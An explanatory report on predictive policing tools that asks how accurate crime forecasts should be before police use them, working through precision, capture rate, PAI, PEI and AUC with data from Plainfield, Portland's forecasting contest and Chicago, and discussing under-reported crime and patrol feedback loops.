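# How accurate should a crime forecasting tool be before police use it, and who should decide?

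## What do crime forecasting tools do, and why is their accuracy disputed?

Crime forecasting tools are software that estimates where or when crime is likely, or who is likely to commit or suffer it, so that police can act beforehand. Most people call the practice predictive policing. The US Department of Justice noted in *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024) that the label is something of a misnomer, because the software produces a forecast and people then decide how to respond, whether by sending a patrol, redesigning a street corner or offering somebody job training. Police forces have bought or built such tools since about 2010, but almost no jurisdiction states how accurate one must be before officers act on it.

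### Boxes on a map and names on a list

A place-based forecast marks small areas, often about the size of a city block, as likely sites of crime in a set period. The best-known product, PredPol, gave a patrol shift a map with a few boxes, each 500 feet on a side. Officers were to drive through the boxes when they had time, or leave a police car there to deter offenders.

The method behind the boxes comes from earthquake research. Each box has a background rate, which reflects how much crime of a given type people have reported there. A new burglary raises the estimate for that box and its neighbours, much as a tremor raises the odds of aftershocks, and the extra risk fades over the following days. The software adds what remains of these increases to the background rate, ranks the boxes by the total, and maps the highest-ranked ones. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Place-Based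 Predictive Policing* (2025), the law professor Andrew Ferguson said burglary might spread like this because the same group comes back, or because whatever made the place easy to rob is still there. The tool he described used crime reports and calls to the police, but not arrests.

Other place-based tools use more kinds of data. One early product added the season, the day of the week, holidays and sporting events. In risk terrain modelling, analysts overlay maps of physical features such as bus stops, liquor stores and vacant buildings and look for spots where several risks coincide. The method can therefore flag a place where nobody has yet reported a crime.

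A person-based forecast scores or ranks individuals by their risk of offending or of becoming victims. The software may use the records of people already known to the police, or links between people connected to past crimes. It usually produces a list for a whole city or one patrol zone, with the highest-risk names at the top.

Chicago's Strategic Subject List, better known as the heat list, is the standard example. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, describes it in a July 2026 overview of the field. Starting in 2012, the city's police scored residents from 0 to 500 on their likelihood of being a "party to violence". By 2016, more than 280,000 of the city's roughly 2.7 million people had scores high enough to attract the department's attention. A "party" could be the shooter or the person shot, so an officer could not tell from a high score whether to warn the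 person or protect them. Robert McDaniel, who was on the list, received a warning visit from the police despite his thin criminal record.

### Why forecasting is possible at all

Crime is concentrated in a small share of places, and those places tend to stay the same from year to year. In Seattle, the criminologist David Weisburd and colleagues found that about 4.5% of the city's blocks accounted for half of all incidents reported over 14 years. A list of those blocks alone would give police a fair forecast for the following year.

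Official figures sometimes make crime look more concentrated than it is. *Protecting Lives, Building Hope* (2026), the UK government's plan to halve knife crime, divides England and Wales into 1.46 million hexagons of about 0.1 square kilometres each and reports that all the knife crime recorded in a year fell in under 2.5% of them. But police there record about 50,000 knife offences a year, which would fill only about 3.4% of the hexagons even if no two fell in the same one. Better evidence of concentration comes from the plan's map of central London, which has a colour for hexagons with 45 offences or more, compared with an average of about 0.03 across England and Wales.

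Shootings also cluster over short periods. Jerry Ratcliffe, a criminologist at Temple University, told the National Academies workshop about an analysis of shootings in Philadelphia. In the two weeks after a shooting, another one within 400 feet was 33% more likely than expected. That could help a patrol commander choose between two streets, but a second shooting is still unlikely because the chance on any one street in any two weeks is tiny. Violence also clusters among people, with a small number of individuals and groups at the highest risk, and person-based tools depend on this.

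Because crime is so concentrated, a forecasting tool can work, but a sergeant with a pin map can also do much of the same job. Ratcliffe argued that police have always made forecasts of some kind, as when a sergeant sends extra officers to an area with a bad reputation, and that those hunches were biased and hard for outsiders to inspect. On this view, the fair test of a tool is whether it improves on what police do now. "The comparison point is not no policing," he said. The R Street Institute accepts the premise but is more skeptical of the products. It finds that where place-based forecasting has worked, it has largely repeated the older practice of sending officers to known hot spots, and that the algorithm's contribution is hard to isolate.

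### How the tools spread, and who gave them up

The term "predictive policing" caught on in the late 2000s, when William Bratton, then chief of the Los Angeles police, began working on crime forecasting with federal officials. In 2009 the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the Department of Justice, funded seven agencies to develop forecasting models. Two years later it supported the use of such models in Chicago and in Shreveport, Louisiana. PredPol came from a collaboration between the Los Angeles police and the University of California, Los Angeles, around 2010, and became the most widely used crime forecasting software in the country. The early tools mostly forecast burglary and theft. Later ones covered robbery, assault and gun crime.

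Police departments then began to abandon these tools. Los Angeles closed LASER, a person-focused programme, in 2019 and dropped PredPol in 2020. Its inspector general had found too little data to show that PredPol reduced crime. Chicago decommissioned the heat list in 2019, and the city's inspector general cited unreliable scores, poorly trained staff and weak control over who could see the list. Rio Rancho, a small city in New Mexico, concluded that the software gave its officers little new information.

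The worst case was in Pasco County, Florida, where the sheriff's office began using an algorithm in 2011 to list likely future offenders, some of them minors. It sent deputies to their homes repeatedly, often at night. Former deputies said they were told to press these people until they moved away or sued. Some did sue, and in 2024 the office paid four residents $105,000 and agreed to end the programme for good. It also acknowledged that it had violated residents' constitutional rights, and the visits would have been unlawful even if the list had been more accurate.

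The withdrawals alone are poor evidence about accuracy. Some forces left because the forecasts seemed weak or redundant, and others because of cost, secrecy, or what officers did with the output. Many forces also kept forecasting and only stopped buying it under that name.

### What police use in 2026

In the United States, SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter and known for its gunshot sensors, has taken over the customers of Geolitica, formerly PredPol. SoundThinking now sells forecasting as part of a wider suite, according to the R Street Institute. Several cities have kept to more open methods. The Department of Justice listed Dallas, Kansas City, Newark, New Orleans and St. Louis as pairing risk terrain modelling with community work, and Cincinnati as combining hot-spot maps with efforts to fix whatever makes a place violent. New York police have run their own forecasting algorithms since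 2013.

The newest American controversy concerns drivers. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns*, an Associated Press investigation (Tau and Burke, 2025), reported that the US Border Patrol scans number plates across much of the country. An algorithm flags vehicles based on their origin, destination and route. Agents may then ask local police to stop the car, and the officer finds a reason such as speeding or an air freshener blocking the view. In September 2026, 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS 'Predictive Policing' Unit is Analyzing Americans' Financial Habits* reported that special units also study people's financial activity. The units are called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams, and a spokesperson for the Border Patrol's parent agency has acknowledged their "intelligence-informed analysis", according to a Military.com report summarised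 by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CBP is surveilling and detaining drivers with suspicious driving patterns*.

These teams guess at what a driver is doing now, while a crime forecast concerns what will happen next, but accuracy can be judged in the same way. For these teams, the measure is how many of the drivers whom police stop are carrying contraband. One former agent told Tau and Burke that the programme in California found contraband 85% of the time once he had learned which patterns looked suspicious, so the figure reflects his skill as much as the algorithm. A former official from another sector knew of no successful seizure that rested on plate patterns alone. A Texas deputy who had searched the car of a businessman, Alek Schott, and found nothing remarked that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". These people worked in different places and may all be right about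 what they saw, but nobody outside the agency can tell without a count of stops and finds.

Even a count of successes would need a rule for what to include. In the case that exposed the units, a team passed on financial information about Kyle Olson, who was driving across Montana. Police there stopped him over an obstructed number plate and charged him with driving under the influence. Cushing and Masnick, in *Predictive policing stories*, quote the agent's explanation, which refers to financial patterns "commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity". The flag did not predict a drink- or drug-driving charge, but an agency keen to show results could easily count the stop as a success.

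Amnesty International UK, which campaigns against police use of crime forecasting tools, reported in February 2025 that at least 33 British forces had used them. Of these, 32 had used tools that make forecasts about places and 11 had used tools that make forecasts about people, so at least ten had used both. The count includes past use, so it may overstate how many forces use such tools today. Amnesty's chief executive, Sacha Deshmukh, said the systems were built on discriminatory data and "serve only to supercharge racism". Improving a tool's score on an accuracy test would not by itself resolve that objection.

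Ministers are expanding the use of place-based tools. The UK government's *Knife crime hotspots to see surge in police operations* (April 2026) announced that the Home Office had given forces its hexagon map and more than £26 million for patrols, cameras and knife-detecting arches in 27 force areas. The map mostly records past offences, which police treat as a guide to future ones. The UK government's *AI to help police catch criminals before they strike* (August 2025) asked researchers to build a more ambitious map that can "detect, track and predict" crime across England and Wales by 2030, using data from police, councils and social services. UKRI's *£50m research and innovation programme launched to make Britain’s streets safer*, which opened the second phase in 2026, gives the associated pilots a target of cutting local targeted crime by 30% but no figure for how often the map has to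 be right.

Outside these two countries, Spain's Interior Ministry runs VioGén, a tool that assesses the risk of gender violence. Its forecasts are person-based, although the people at risk are those the police hope to protect.

### Why people disagree about accuracy

Much of the dispute over accuracy arises because the tools forecast crime for small areas over short periods. On any one block on any one day, there will probably be no crime, so a tool can correctly identify blocks that are more dangerous than average and still be wrong nearly every time. An analysis of about 23,600 forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, found that they almost never matched a reported crime. Judging the software by that result requires knowing how well a simple list of the previous year's highest-crime blocks would have done on the same days.

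The records are also in dispute. They contain what people reported and what officers noticed, and officers notice more where they already patrol. If a forecast sends a patrol to a street and the patrol makes arrests there, the arrests can seem to confirm the forecast. A visible police car may instead scare off a burglar, and a sound forecast is then counted as a miss.

### Two meanings of "threshold"

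An accuracy threshold can mean a minimum standard or an alert cut-off. The minimum standard is the level of performance a tool must reach before police may use it. The alert cut-off is the score above which the tool flags a place or a person. On Chicago's scale, flagging everyone above 250 would have produced a far longer list than flagging everyone above 400, but choosing either cut-off would not have settled whether the scores were good enough to use.

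How accurate a tool looks depends on the cut-off police use to decide which people or places to flag. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a tool ranks 10,000 people, of whom 100 will be involved in a shooting next year. If the police flag the top 50 names, 10 of them, or 20%, turn out to be right. If they flag the top 500, they might identify 40 of the 100, but only 8% of the names are right. A law requiring at least 10% of flagged names to be correct would pass the tool in the first case and fail it in the second. A force with a weak tool could meet such a law by shortening its list, but it would then miss 90 of the 100 people. A minimum standard therefore has to fix how many people or places the police will flag, or at least require testing at the cut-off they will use.

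With place-based tools, staffing usually determines how many places are flagged. A city of 100 square miles contains about 11,000 boxes of the size PredPol uses. If ten cars are free and each can cover two boxes in a shift, the city will flag 20 boxes, however high or low their scores are.

### How accurate, and who decides?

In England and Wales, a new national centre called PoliceAI tests how well police AI tools perform but makes no ethical judgement on whether a force should use them, according to the UK government's *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026). Each chief officer decides that, so two neighbouring forces could look at the same test results and reach opposite conclusions.

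The accuracy required, and who should decide it, may differ between tools that forecast places and tools that list people. When a tool marks the wrong area for patrol, an officer spends fifteen minutes on a quiet street. This mostly affects the police, and a chief already answers for how patrols spend their time. But the effect is limited in this way only if officers use the forecast just to decide where to patrol. Ferguson raised the concern that officers would treat a forecast as grounds for stopping whoever happened to be there, in which case errors would harm passers-by.

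When a tool wrongly flags a person, the harm falls on that one person from the start, and they may never learn why. The owner of a small Texas trucking company told Tau and Burke that he had spent about $20,000 on legal fees after police stopped one of his drivers at the Border Patrol's request. The driver had cash from customers and no contraband, and prosecutors brought no charges. A mistake that serious calls for a higher standard of accuracy than a wasted patrol does. Someone other than the police should set that standard, since the police do not suffer the harm.

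## What does "accuracy" mean for a crime forecast?

In everyday use, accuracy is the share of forecasts that turn out right. That number is nearly useless for crime, because a forecast of no crime at a given place and time is almost always correct. Plainfield, New Jersey, covers about six square miles, and its police recorded 139 robberies and aggravated assaults over 297 days in 2018. An analyst who divided the city into 600-foot squares and forecast no robbery or aggravated assault in any square on any day would have been right 99.9% of the time.

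When a tool flags a place, either the crime happens there (a hit) or it does not (a false alarm). When the tool does not flag a place, either the crime happens anyway (a miss) or nothing does. Researchers mostly ignore the unflagged places where nothing happened, which are numerous and easy to get right, and base their measures on hits, false alarms and misses. Joshi, D'Ath and colleagues (2020), in *Considerations for developing predictive models of crime*, reviewed more than ten measures and found no consensus on which to use.

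### Precision and capture rate

Precision is the share of flagged places where the predicted crime then occurs:

precision = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms)

Capture rate is the share of all crimes that fall inside the flagged places:

capture rate = crimes inside flagged places ÷ all crimes

Crime-mapping papers call the capture rate the "hit rate", but most people would take a hit rate of 14% to mean that 14% of the forecasts came true.

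The two numbers can differ widely, as they did in Plainfield. *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes*, a 2023 investigation by the technology newsroom The Markup, compared PredPol's forecasts for the city with recorded crimes. Because patrols can deter the crimes that the software forecasts, reporters asked 38 police departments for logs of where officers went. Only Plainfield supplied enough of them. Officials there said they never used the software to direct patrols, and officers had turned up, by coincidence, at only 129 of the 23,760 forecast locations. The Markup dropped those 129 and tested the rest. This was close to a silent test, in which forecasts are recorded but not given to officers.

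Each forecast named a type of crime, a box and a shift of 11 hours and 15 minutes. The reporters counted it as correct if the police had a report of that type of crime inside the box during the shift. The size and position of PredPol's 500-foot boxes varied a little, so the reporters used 600-foot boxes, which could raise the share of correct forecasts but not lower it.

The software forecast robbery and aggravated assault as one category, and 32 of its 5,722 forecasts were correct, a precision of 0.6%. Some forecasts overlapped, so those 32 covered only 20 of the city's 139 recorded crimes of this type, a capture rate of 14%. An officer who went to a flagged box would almost never have found a robbery or aggravated assault. Burglary forecasts did worse on both measures. About 0.1% of the 10,141 forecasts were correct, and they captured 8 of 116 burglaries, or 7%.

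The investigation's main finding was that the software was right less than 1% of the time. But no software could have done much better while issuing so many forecasts. PredPol issued about 19 robbery and assault forecasts a day for Plainfield, which had one such crime every two days. Even if each of the 139 crimes had fallen in a different forecast box, precision would have been only 2.4%. This volume of forecasts was not unusual. Plainfield received about 80 a day for all types of crime, while the median for the other 37 places that The Markup had studied was 107. Niles, Illinois, with around half of Plainfield's population, received 231.

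Precision also depends on what counts as a hit. When the reporters accepted reports of any type, including public drinking and illegal dumping, the share of forecasts with a match rose to 18%. The length of the forecast window matters too. Andrew Ferguson, the law professor, told The Markup that a window covering a whole shift defeated the purpose of getting officers to the right place at the right time. A two-hour window would suit patrols better but would lower precision, because fewer crimes happen in two hours than in eleven.

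Low precision can do harm as well as waste petrol. The criminologist David Weisburd, who in 2011 had reviewed an academic paper co-written by two of the company's founders, told the reporters that forecasting crime where none occurs is destructive. "If you send the police somewhere, bad things could happen there," he said. The capture rate does not reflect this risk because it leaves out false alarms, so a force that flagged the entire city would have a capture rate of 100%.

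### The predictive accuracy index

The predictive accuracy index (PAI) deals with that problem by dividing the capture rate by the share of the area that the tool flagged:

PAI = (n ÷ N) ÷ (a ÷ A)

Here n is the number of crimes in the flagged area, N is the number in the whole city, a is the size of the flagged area and A is the size of the city. If a tool flags 2% of a city and 10% of the city's crime happens there, the PAI is 5, so crime is five times as dense in the flagged area as in the whole city. Flagging places at random gives a PAI of 1 on average.

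The Markup published no PAI for Plainfield, but its counts allow a rough estimate. A 600-foot box covers 360,000 square feet, or 0.215% of a city of six square miles. The 5,722 robbery and assault forecasts over the 297 days from 25 February to 18 December average 19.3 boxes a day, or 4.1% of the city. Each forecast was active for 11.25 hours, so on average 1.9% of the city was under a forecast at any moment. The same calculation for burglary gives 3.4%.

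| Plainfield, 25 February to 18 December 2018 | Robbery and aggravated assault | Burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 5,722 | 10,141 |
| Crimes on record | 139 | 116 |
| Crimes caught | 20 | 8 |
| Capture rate | 14.4% | 6.9% |
| Share of the city flagged, averaged over time | 1.9% | 3.4% |
| Estimated PAI | about 7 | about 2 |

These figures depend on several assumptions. They use the 600-foot box because the reporters counted matches with it. PredPol's own smaller box would cut the flagged area by about 30%, but it would also lose some of the matches. The figures also treat every hour alike. Four shifts of more than 11 hours must overlap, and if they overlapped in the evening, when there may be more robberies, then part of the score comes from the time of day rather than the choice of place. Overlapping forecasts also make the flagged area look bigger than it was. If all the forecasts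 overlapped as often as the 32 correct ones did, the PAI for robbery and assault would be nearly 12. The Markup has put its data and code online, so a more exact figure could be calculated.

The Markup concluded that the software predicted crime "slightly better than blindly throwing darts at a map". That is too harsh for robberies and assaults, because random boxes covering the same area would have caught about three of them and the software caught 20. It is about right for burglaries, where random boxes would have caught four and the software caught eight. Random boxes would do that well about one time in twenty, so the software's burglary result could be luck.

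Beating random guesses is a low bar, though, because no police force sends out its cars at random. The results also come from only one small city, Plainfield, and may not carry over to a place like Los Angeles. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote that the company had warned her department that the product might not be very effective where there is little crime.

### The Portland contest

A forecasting contest held by the National Institute of Justice in 2017 shows what happens to PAI when many people try to maximise it. Police in Portland, Oregon, supplied five years of calls for service, which are requests for police to attend. Contestants had to divide the city's 147.71 square miles into equal cells, none smaller than a 250-foot square or larger than a 600-foot one, and flag between 0.25 and 0.75 square miles in total. They filed their forecasts by 28 February for periods that began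 the next day and ran for between one week and three months. Nobody could tune a method to the results, because the calls had not yet come in.

There were four categories: burglary, vehicle theft, street crime and all calls. "Street crime" took in robbery, assault and gunfire, but also disturbances and threats. A pot of $1.2 million went to the best entries by two measures, PAI and the prediction efficiency index (PEI). PEI compares a forecast with the best one that anybody could have made with hindsight:

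PEI = PAI ÷ highest possible PAI = n ÷ n*

In this formula, n* is the largest number of crimes that fell within any set of cells with the same total area. A PEI of 1 means the forecaster picked the best possible cells.

The official results of the National Institute of Justice's *Real-Time Crime Forecasting Challenge* list entries from five students, 42 small teams or businesses and 15 large businesses. No algorithm did well across every category and period, according to Hunt (2018), one of the institute's own scientists, in *NIJ's Real-Time Crime Forecasting Challenge*. Two teams in the large-business division won nine prizes each, and they had tuned their methods for different measures. Mohler and Porter tuned theirs for PAI, as they describe in *Rotational grid, PAI-maximizing crime forecasts*, which lists PredPol as an affiliation for Mohler. The other team tuned for PEI and describes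 its approach in *Scalable High-Resolution Forecasting of Sparse Spatiotemporal Events with Kernel Methods* (Flaxman, Chirico and colleagues, 2018).

Over three months, the better of Mohler and Porter's two models scored a PAI of 87.0 for street crime. The areas it flagged covered about 0.17% of the city and contained 1,253 of 8,480 calls, or 15%. For burglary, the best PAI was 17.6, compared with Plainfield's 2, but the flagged areas contained only 8 of 268 burglaries.

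Even with a score of 17.6, a burglary was unlikely in any one flagged cell on a given day. The team used the smallest cells the rules allowed, so a quarter of a square mile held about 112 of them. Eight burglaries happened in those cells over 92 days, so if an officer picked one cell and one day, the chance of a burglary there that day was about 1 in 1,300. Someone who knew where the burglaries would happen could have chosen 112 cells that caught at least 112 burglaries, which puts the model's PEI at 0.07 or less.

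Results differed between rare and common crimes throughout the contest. Flaxman and colleagues report that the best entries for all calls reached a PEI of nearly 0.9 over one week and 0.97 over longer periods, which left little room for improvement in busy categories. Burglary forecasts improved little over longer periods. The team could not tell whether burglary is inherently harder to forecast or whether there was too little data.

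Scores are also unstable when crimes are rare. Mohler and Porter's best one-week burglary score, 29.5, came from correctly forecasting the location of one burglary out of 20. If that burglary had happened a few streets away, the score would have been zero. Over two weeks, their better model correctly forecast the locations of two burglaries and scored 28.7, while the other scored half as much, evidently because it got only one right. When Flaxman and colleagues tested thousands of settings for their own method on past data, 44% of the settings scored zero on one-week burglary forecasts.

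### Why one PAI figure would make a poor standard

If a legislature wrote a minimum PAI into law, a forecaster could easily meet it without forecasting any better, as the Portland results show.

The simplest way to raise the score is to move the grid. Mohler and Porter let a computer choose the angle, position and proportions of the cells, keeping their area the same, and compared the result with a fixed grid. With the same forecasting method, the PAI rose from 13.6 to 18.1 for burglary and from 78.8 to 85.0 for street crime. If the law had required a PAI of 15 for burglary, the method would have passed only with the adjusted grid. Part of this gain may be real, since a grid that lines up with the streets wastes less patrol time. The gain may be smaller elsewhere. Flaxman and colleagues gained only 0.029 in PEI by rotating their grid, though some types of crime benefited more.

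Hunt found that forecasts with smaller cells, or with a smaller total flagged area, had higher PAIs but no better PEIs. He warned that a police department could seem more effective after switching to smaller cells even if its strategy had made no difference, and suggested that PAI might need a penalty for cell size.

A forecaster can also raise the PAI by finding less crime. Joshi and colleagues give an invented example in which one model finds a city's three worst hot spots, which hold 27% of the crime in 3% of the area. Its PAI is 9. Another model finds only the single worst one, with 10% of the crime in 1% of the area, and its PAI is 10. Most police chiefs would rather have the model that found three. The researchers propose a penalised version:

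penalised PAI = (n ÷ N) ÷ (a ÷ A)^α

The user sets α between 0 and 1. The formula gives the ordinary PAI when α is 1 and the capture rate when α is 0. When α is 0.9, the model with three hot spots scores slightly higher, 6.34 to 6.31. They suggest choosing α so that the score peaks at the amount of ground police can patrol. This works, but it makes an important decision through an exponent that few people outside the field would know how to question.

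PAI also depends on where the city boundary lies. If Plainfield annexed six square miles of empty fields, its PAIs would double because the flagged boxes would make up half as large a share of the city. The highest possible PAI depends on how much of the city the tool flags. It is about 50 when the tool flags 1.9% of the city, as in Plainfield, and was about 590 at the smallest area the Portland rules allowed. Comparing a PAI of 7 from Plainfield with one of 87 from Portland therefore shows very little about which software is better.

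A rule could avoid most of these problems by fixing in advance the type of crime, the size and layout of the cells, the total area flagged, the length of the forecast period and the boundary of the city. It would also need a minimum number of crimes in the test, so that no tool passes because it predicted a single burglary. Once the flagged area and the boundary are fixed, PAI is the capture rate multiplied by a constant. In Portland, at the smallest area, each 1% of crime captured added 5.9 to PAI. Mohler and Porter make a similar point about PEI, which ranks forecasts in the same order as PAI when they all flag the same area. A regulator who had fixed all these details could write the rule as a capture rate instead of PAI, which the public would understand more easily.

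None of this settles how accurate a forecast should be. Flaxman and colleagues, who were contestants, end by asking what level of accuracy would be acceptable for any crime forecasting method, but they do not answer the question.

### Whether the hot spots stay hot

PAI and PEI each describe one test period. A police force that signs a three-year contract, or plans its patrols a year ahead, also wants to know whether the flagged places will keep their share of the crime. The recapture rate index compares two periods for the same set of places:

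recapture rate index = (n₂ ÷ n₁) ÷ (N₂ ÷ N₁)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the crimes in the flagged places in the earlier and later periods, and N₁ and N₂ are the crimes in the whole city. In an invented example, the flagged blocks had 100 of a city's 1,000 robberies last year and 90 of its 1,200 this year. The index is 0.9 ÷ 1.2, or 0.75, so the blocks' share of the city's robberies is three quarters of what it was. A value somewhat below 1 is normal, because some blocks are flagged after an unlucky year and then return to their usual level.

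The index does not measure how much of the city's crime occurs in the flagged places, so blocks with 1% of it in both years score a perfect 1. Joshi and colleagues point out that stability is not always desirable, because a good model's forecasts should move when crime moves. They advise reading measures of stability alongside measures of accuracy.

### The "90% accurate" headline

The most widely quoted accuracy figure for a crime forecast came from a different kind of measure. In 2022, Victor Rotaru, Ishanu Chattopadhyay and colleagues at the University of Chicago published a model that forecasts crime one week ahead in squares about 1,000 feet across. The university's announcement, *Algorithm predicts crime a week in advance*, reported "about 90% accuracy". News sites repeated the figure, including TechSpot in midian182's *Newly developed algorithm able to predict crime a week in advance*.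 Many readers probably took this to mean that nine out of ten forecasts come true.

The 90% is an area under the curve, or AUC, which measures how well a tool ranks cases from riskier to safer. Imagine lowering the alert cut-off step by step from the highest score to the lowest. At each step, plot the share of crime locations that the tool flags against the share of crime-free locations that it flags by mistake. The points trace a curve, and the AUC is the area beneath it. It can also be read as a probability:

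AUC = chance that a randomly chosen case with a crime has a higher score than a randomly chosen case without one

Ties count as half. A coin flip gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The AUC covers every possible cut-off, including ones that would send police to half the city. The criminologist Wheeler uses homicides in London to show why this is a problem in *Plotting Predictive Crime Curves*. He ranked 4,831 small areas by their number of assaults from 2008 to 2017 and checked the ranking against the 147 homicides from the start of 2018 to February 2019. The AUC was 0.66, clearly better than chance. But the PAI for the top 30 or so areas was only between 3 and 5, which means they contained about three to five of the 147 homicides. Wheeler concluded that "Better than random predictions are not necessarily good enough."

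The Chicago model ranks far better than that. An earlier version of the research, *Long-range Event-level Prediction and Response Simulation for Urban Crime and Global Terrorism* (2019), gives an average AUC of about 90% for crime of any kind and 87% each for property crime and violent crime. The researchers averaged the AUCs of individual squares, so the 90% figure means that, in a typical square, the model scores a day with a crime higher than a day without one about nine times in ten. A patrol commander has to choose between squares on the same day, which is a different problem.

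A 90% AUC also does not imply 90% precision. In the Chicago data, property crime occurred in a typical square on about 7% of days, so of 1,000 squares on one day, about 70 would have a property crime and 930 would not. *Long-range Event-level Prediction and Response Simulation for Urban Crime and Global Terrorism* reports that the model caught a median of 78% of events while wrongly flagging fewer than 20% of the crime-free cases. At those rates it would flag about 55 of the 70 squares with a crime and up to 186 of the others, so roughly 23% of the flagged squares would have a crime. A stricter cut-off flags fewer squares and has higher precision, but the highest precision reported for Chicago is 43% for property crime and 46% for violent crime.

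These are far higher than Plainfield's 0.6%, but the Chicago test differed in ways that each made a hit more likely. Its squares have almost three times the area of the boxes that The Markup used. The researchers left out squares where crime occurred on fewer than 5% of days, combined burglary with theft and vehicle theft, and counted a forecast as correct if the crime came a day early or a day late.

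The researchers also calculated accuracy in the everyday sense, the share of forecasts that were correct. For property crime in Chicago, it was 93%. Property crime occurred on 7% of days, so forecasting no crime every day would also have scored 93%.

They then ran the model on the Portland contest data and beat the best entries in all but one category. The result is impressive, but it came from a backtest, in which the researchers held back part of the past data and checked the forecasts against it. The contestants had filed their forecasts before the calls came in, whereas by 2022 the data on those calls had been public for years.

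No police department had adopted the model when *Evidence of What, for Whom?* (2024) examined the debate around it, and Chattopadhyay has said that police should not use it to swarm neighbourhoods. If a force did want to use it, a commander with enough cars for 20 squares would need to know how many of the 20 highest-scoring squares turned out to have a crime, which nobody can work out from an average AUC.

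## Can police records show whether a forecast was right?

The commander would look in police records to find out how many of those 20 squares had a crime. Plainfield's 0.6% and Portland's PAI of 87 both depend on such records, because the testers counted a forecast as correct when they found a matching report or call. But the records leave out crimes that nobody reported, overrepresent places where officers spend more time, and cannot include crimes that a patrol prevented.

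### Crimes that nobody reports

The US Bureau of Justice Statistics estimates how much crime is missing from police records by asking a national sample of people whether they have been victims of crime and whether the police found out. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) estimates that police learned of 48% of violent crimes and 30% of property crimes in 2024. The estimates were 75% for car theft, 41% for burglary and 25% for other household theft.

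Some of these figures are uncertain. In a single year, the share for robbery rose from 42% to 73%, and the share for rape and sexual assault fell from 46% to 24%. The bureau was testing a new questionnaire in 2024, so only half the usual sample answered the old one. Asher, in *Deciphering The 2024 National Crime Victimization Survey*, thinks the smaller sample is the most likely reason for the similar jump for serious violence as a whole. The statistician Lohr (2025), in *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics*, adds that only about 49% of the people selected took part, and that the published margins of error do not account for how the rest may differ.

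The new questionnaire picks up far more crime. *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) gives 138.0 property crimes per 1,000 households for 2024, compared with 97.6 from the old questionnaire. *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out* (Asher, 2026) reports that the gap was generally wider for crimes that victims often don't report to police. Victims therefore probably report a smaller share of crimes than the old survey suggests.

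Unreported crimes would have a limited effect on accuracy scores if victims everywhere reported the same share. If 40% of burglaries reached the police in every neighbourhood, the records would miss 60% of burglaries both in the flagged boxes and in the rest of the city, so the capture rate and PAI would stay about the same. Precision would fall, because a flagged box with an unreported burglary counts as a false alarm. But PredPol's precision in Plainfield would be very low even after correcting for this. If police there learned of only 41% of burglaries, the software's true precision would be about 0.2% instead of 0.1%.

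Uneven reporting is more serious. Suppose two districts have 100 burglaries each, and victims report 60 in one and 30 in the other. In police records, a tool that flags the first district appears to capture two thirds of the burglaries, but it actually captures half.

A regulator cannot assume that poor or Black neighbourhoods report a smaller share of crimes. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) reviews the American evidence and finds that people report more often when they are older, female or injured, or when the offender had a weapon. In one study, victims reported 44% of assaults by Black offenders on Black victims, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial pairings. Neighbourhood disadvantage was linked to the reporting of simple assaults, but not of robberies or aggravated assaults.

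Akpinar and her colleagues then simulated a city, since nobody knows the true number of crimes in a real one. They used a 2014 survey of about 10,000 people in 19 districts of Bogotá, Colombia. Depending on the district, 5% to 18% of residents had been victims in the past half-year, and 13% to 33% of victims had told the police. The researchers generated six years of crimes and reports at these rates. They trained an earthquake-style model like PredPol's once on all the crimes and once on only the reported ones, and had each version flag 50 one-kilometre squares a day.

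The model trained on all the crimes gave every district about the right number of flagged squares, but the model trained on reports did not. Usaquén had the highest share of victims in the city and the lowest reporting rate, and it got only a fifth of the squares it should have had. Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported, got 26% more than it should have. On average, a square in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much true crime as one in Kennedy before the model flagged it. An ordinary backtest would not have revealed these errors, because it would have checked the forecasts against the same incomplete reports.

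A simple moving average of past crime counts made much the same errors, so the problem was the data. The researchers then divided each forecast by the district's reporting rate. This gave most districts roughly the right number of squares, but often the wrong ones, and fixing that would take a separate survey in each of hundreds of tiny areas. Published reporting rates from the American survey cover only the country and its urban, suburban and rural areas as a whole, so a US police force could not use them to make even the district-level correction. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes a cheaper check, which looks for areas whose records differ from those of similar areas, but cautions that this does not estimate the missing crime.

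Officers may also reject a corrected forecast. In a preliminary draft, *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions*, González, De Martini and colleagues (2025) showed 182 Colombian police captains the reporting rates of two invented neighbourhoods and asked which had more crime. A neighbourhood with 100 reports and a 50% reporting rate, for example, has more crimes (200) than one with 120 reports and a 75% rate (160). The captains chose correctly 77% of the time when the rates made no difference to the answer, but 41% of the time, worse than chance, when they did. Those who ignored the rates also tended to overrule an algorithm that had allowed for them.

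### Crimes that police find because they are there

Police also add to the records themselves. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) distinguish reported incidents, which residents bring to the police, from discovered incidents, which officers come across on patrol. Officers can discover crime only where they go, and a forecasting tool may have sent them there.

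Their model has one officer, two neighbourhoods and an urn of coloured balls. Each ball stands for a recorded crime, and its colour shows the neighbourhood. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the neighbourhood it represents. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. The mix of balls is both the crime record and the forecast.

Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to either neighbourhood, but the urn starts with 60 balls for the east and 40 for the west because police used to favour the east. Over the next 100 days, the officer spends about 60 days in the east and finds 6 crimes, and about 40 days in the west and finds 4. The urn now holds 66 balls and 44, which is still 60 to 40. More data has not corrected the original mistake, because new records depend on patrols as well as crime:

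east's share of new records = (east's crime rate × visits to the east) ÷ (the same product for both neighbourhoods, added together)

In practice the mix of balls in the urn will drift by chance. Ensign and colleagues show that it settles at a random value, and that the odds of each value depend only on the balls in the urn at the start.

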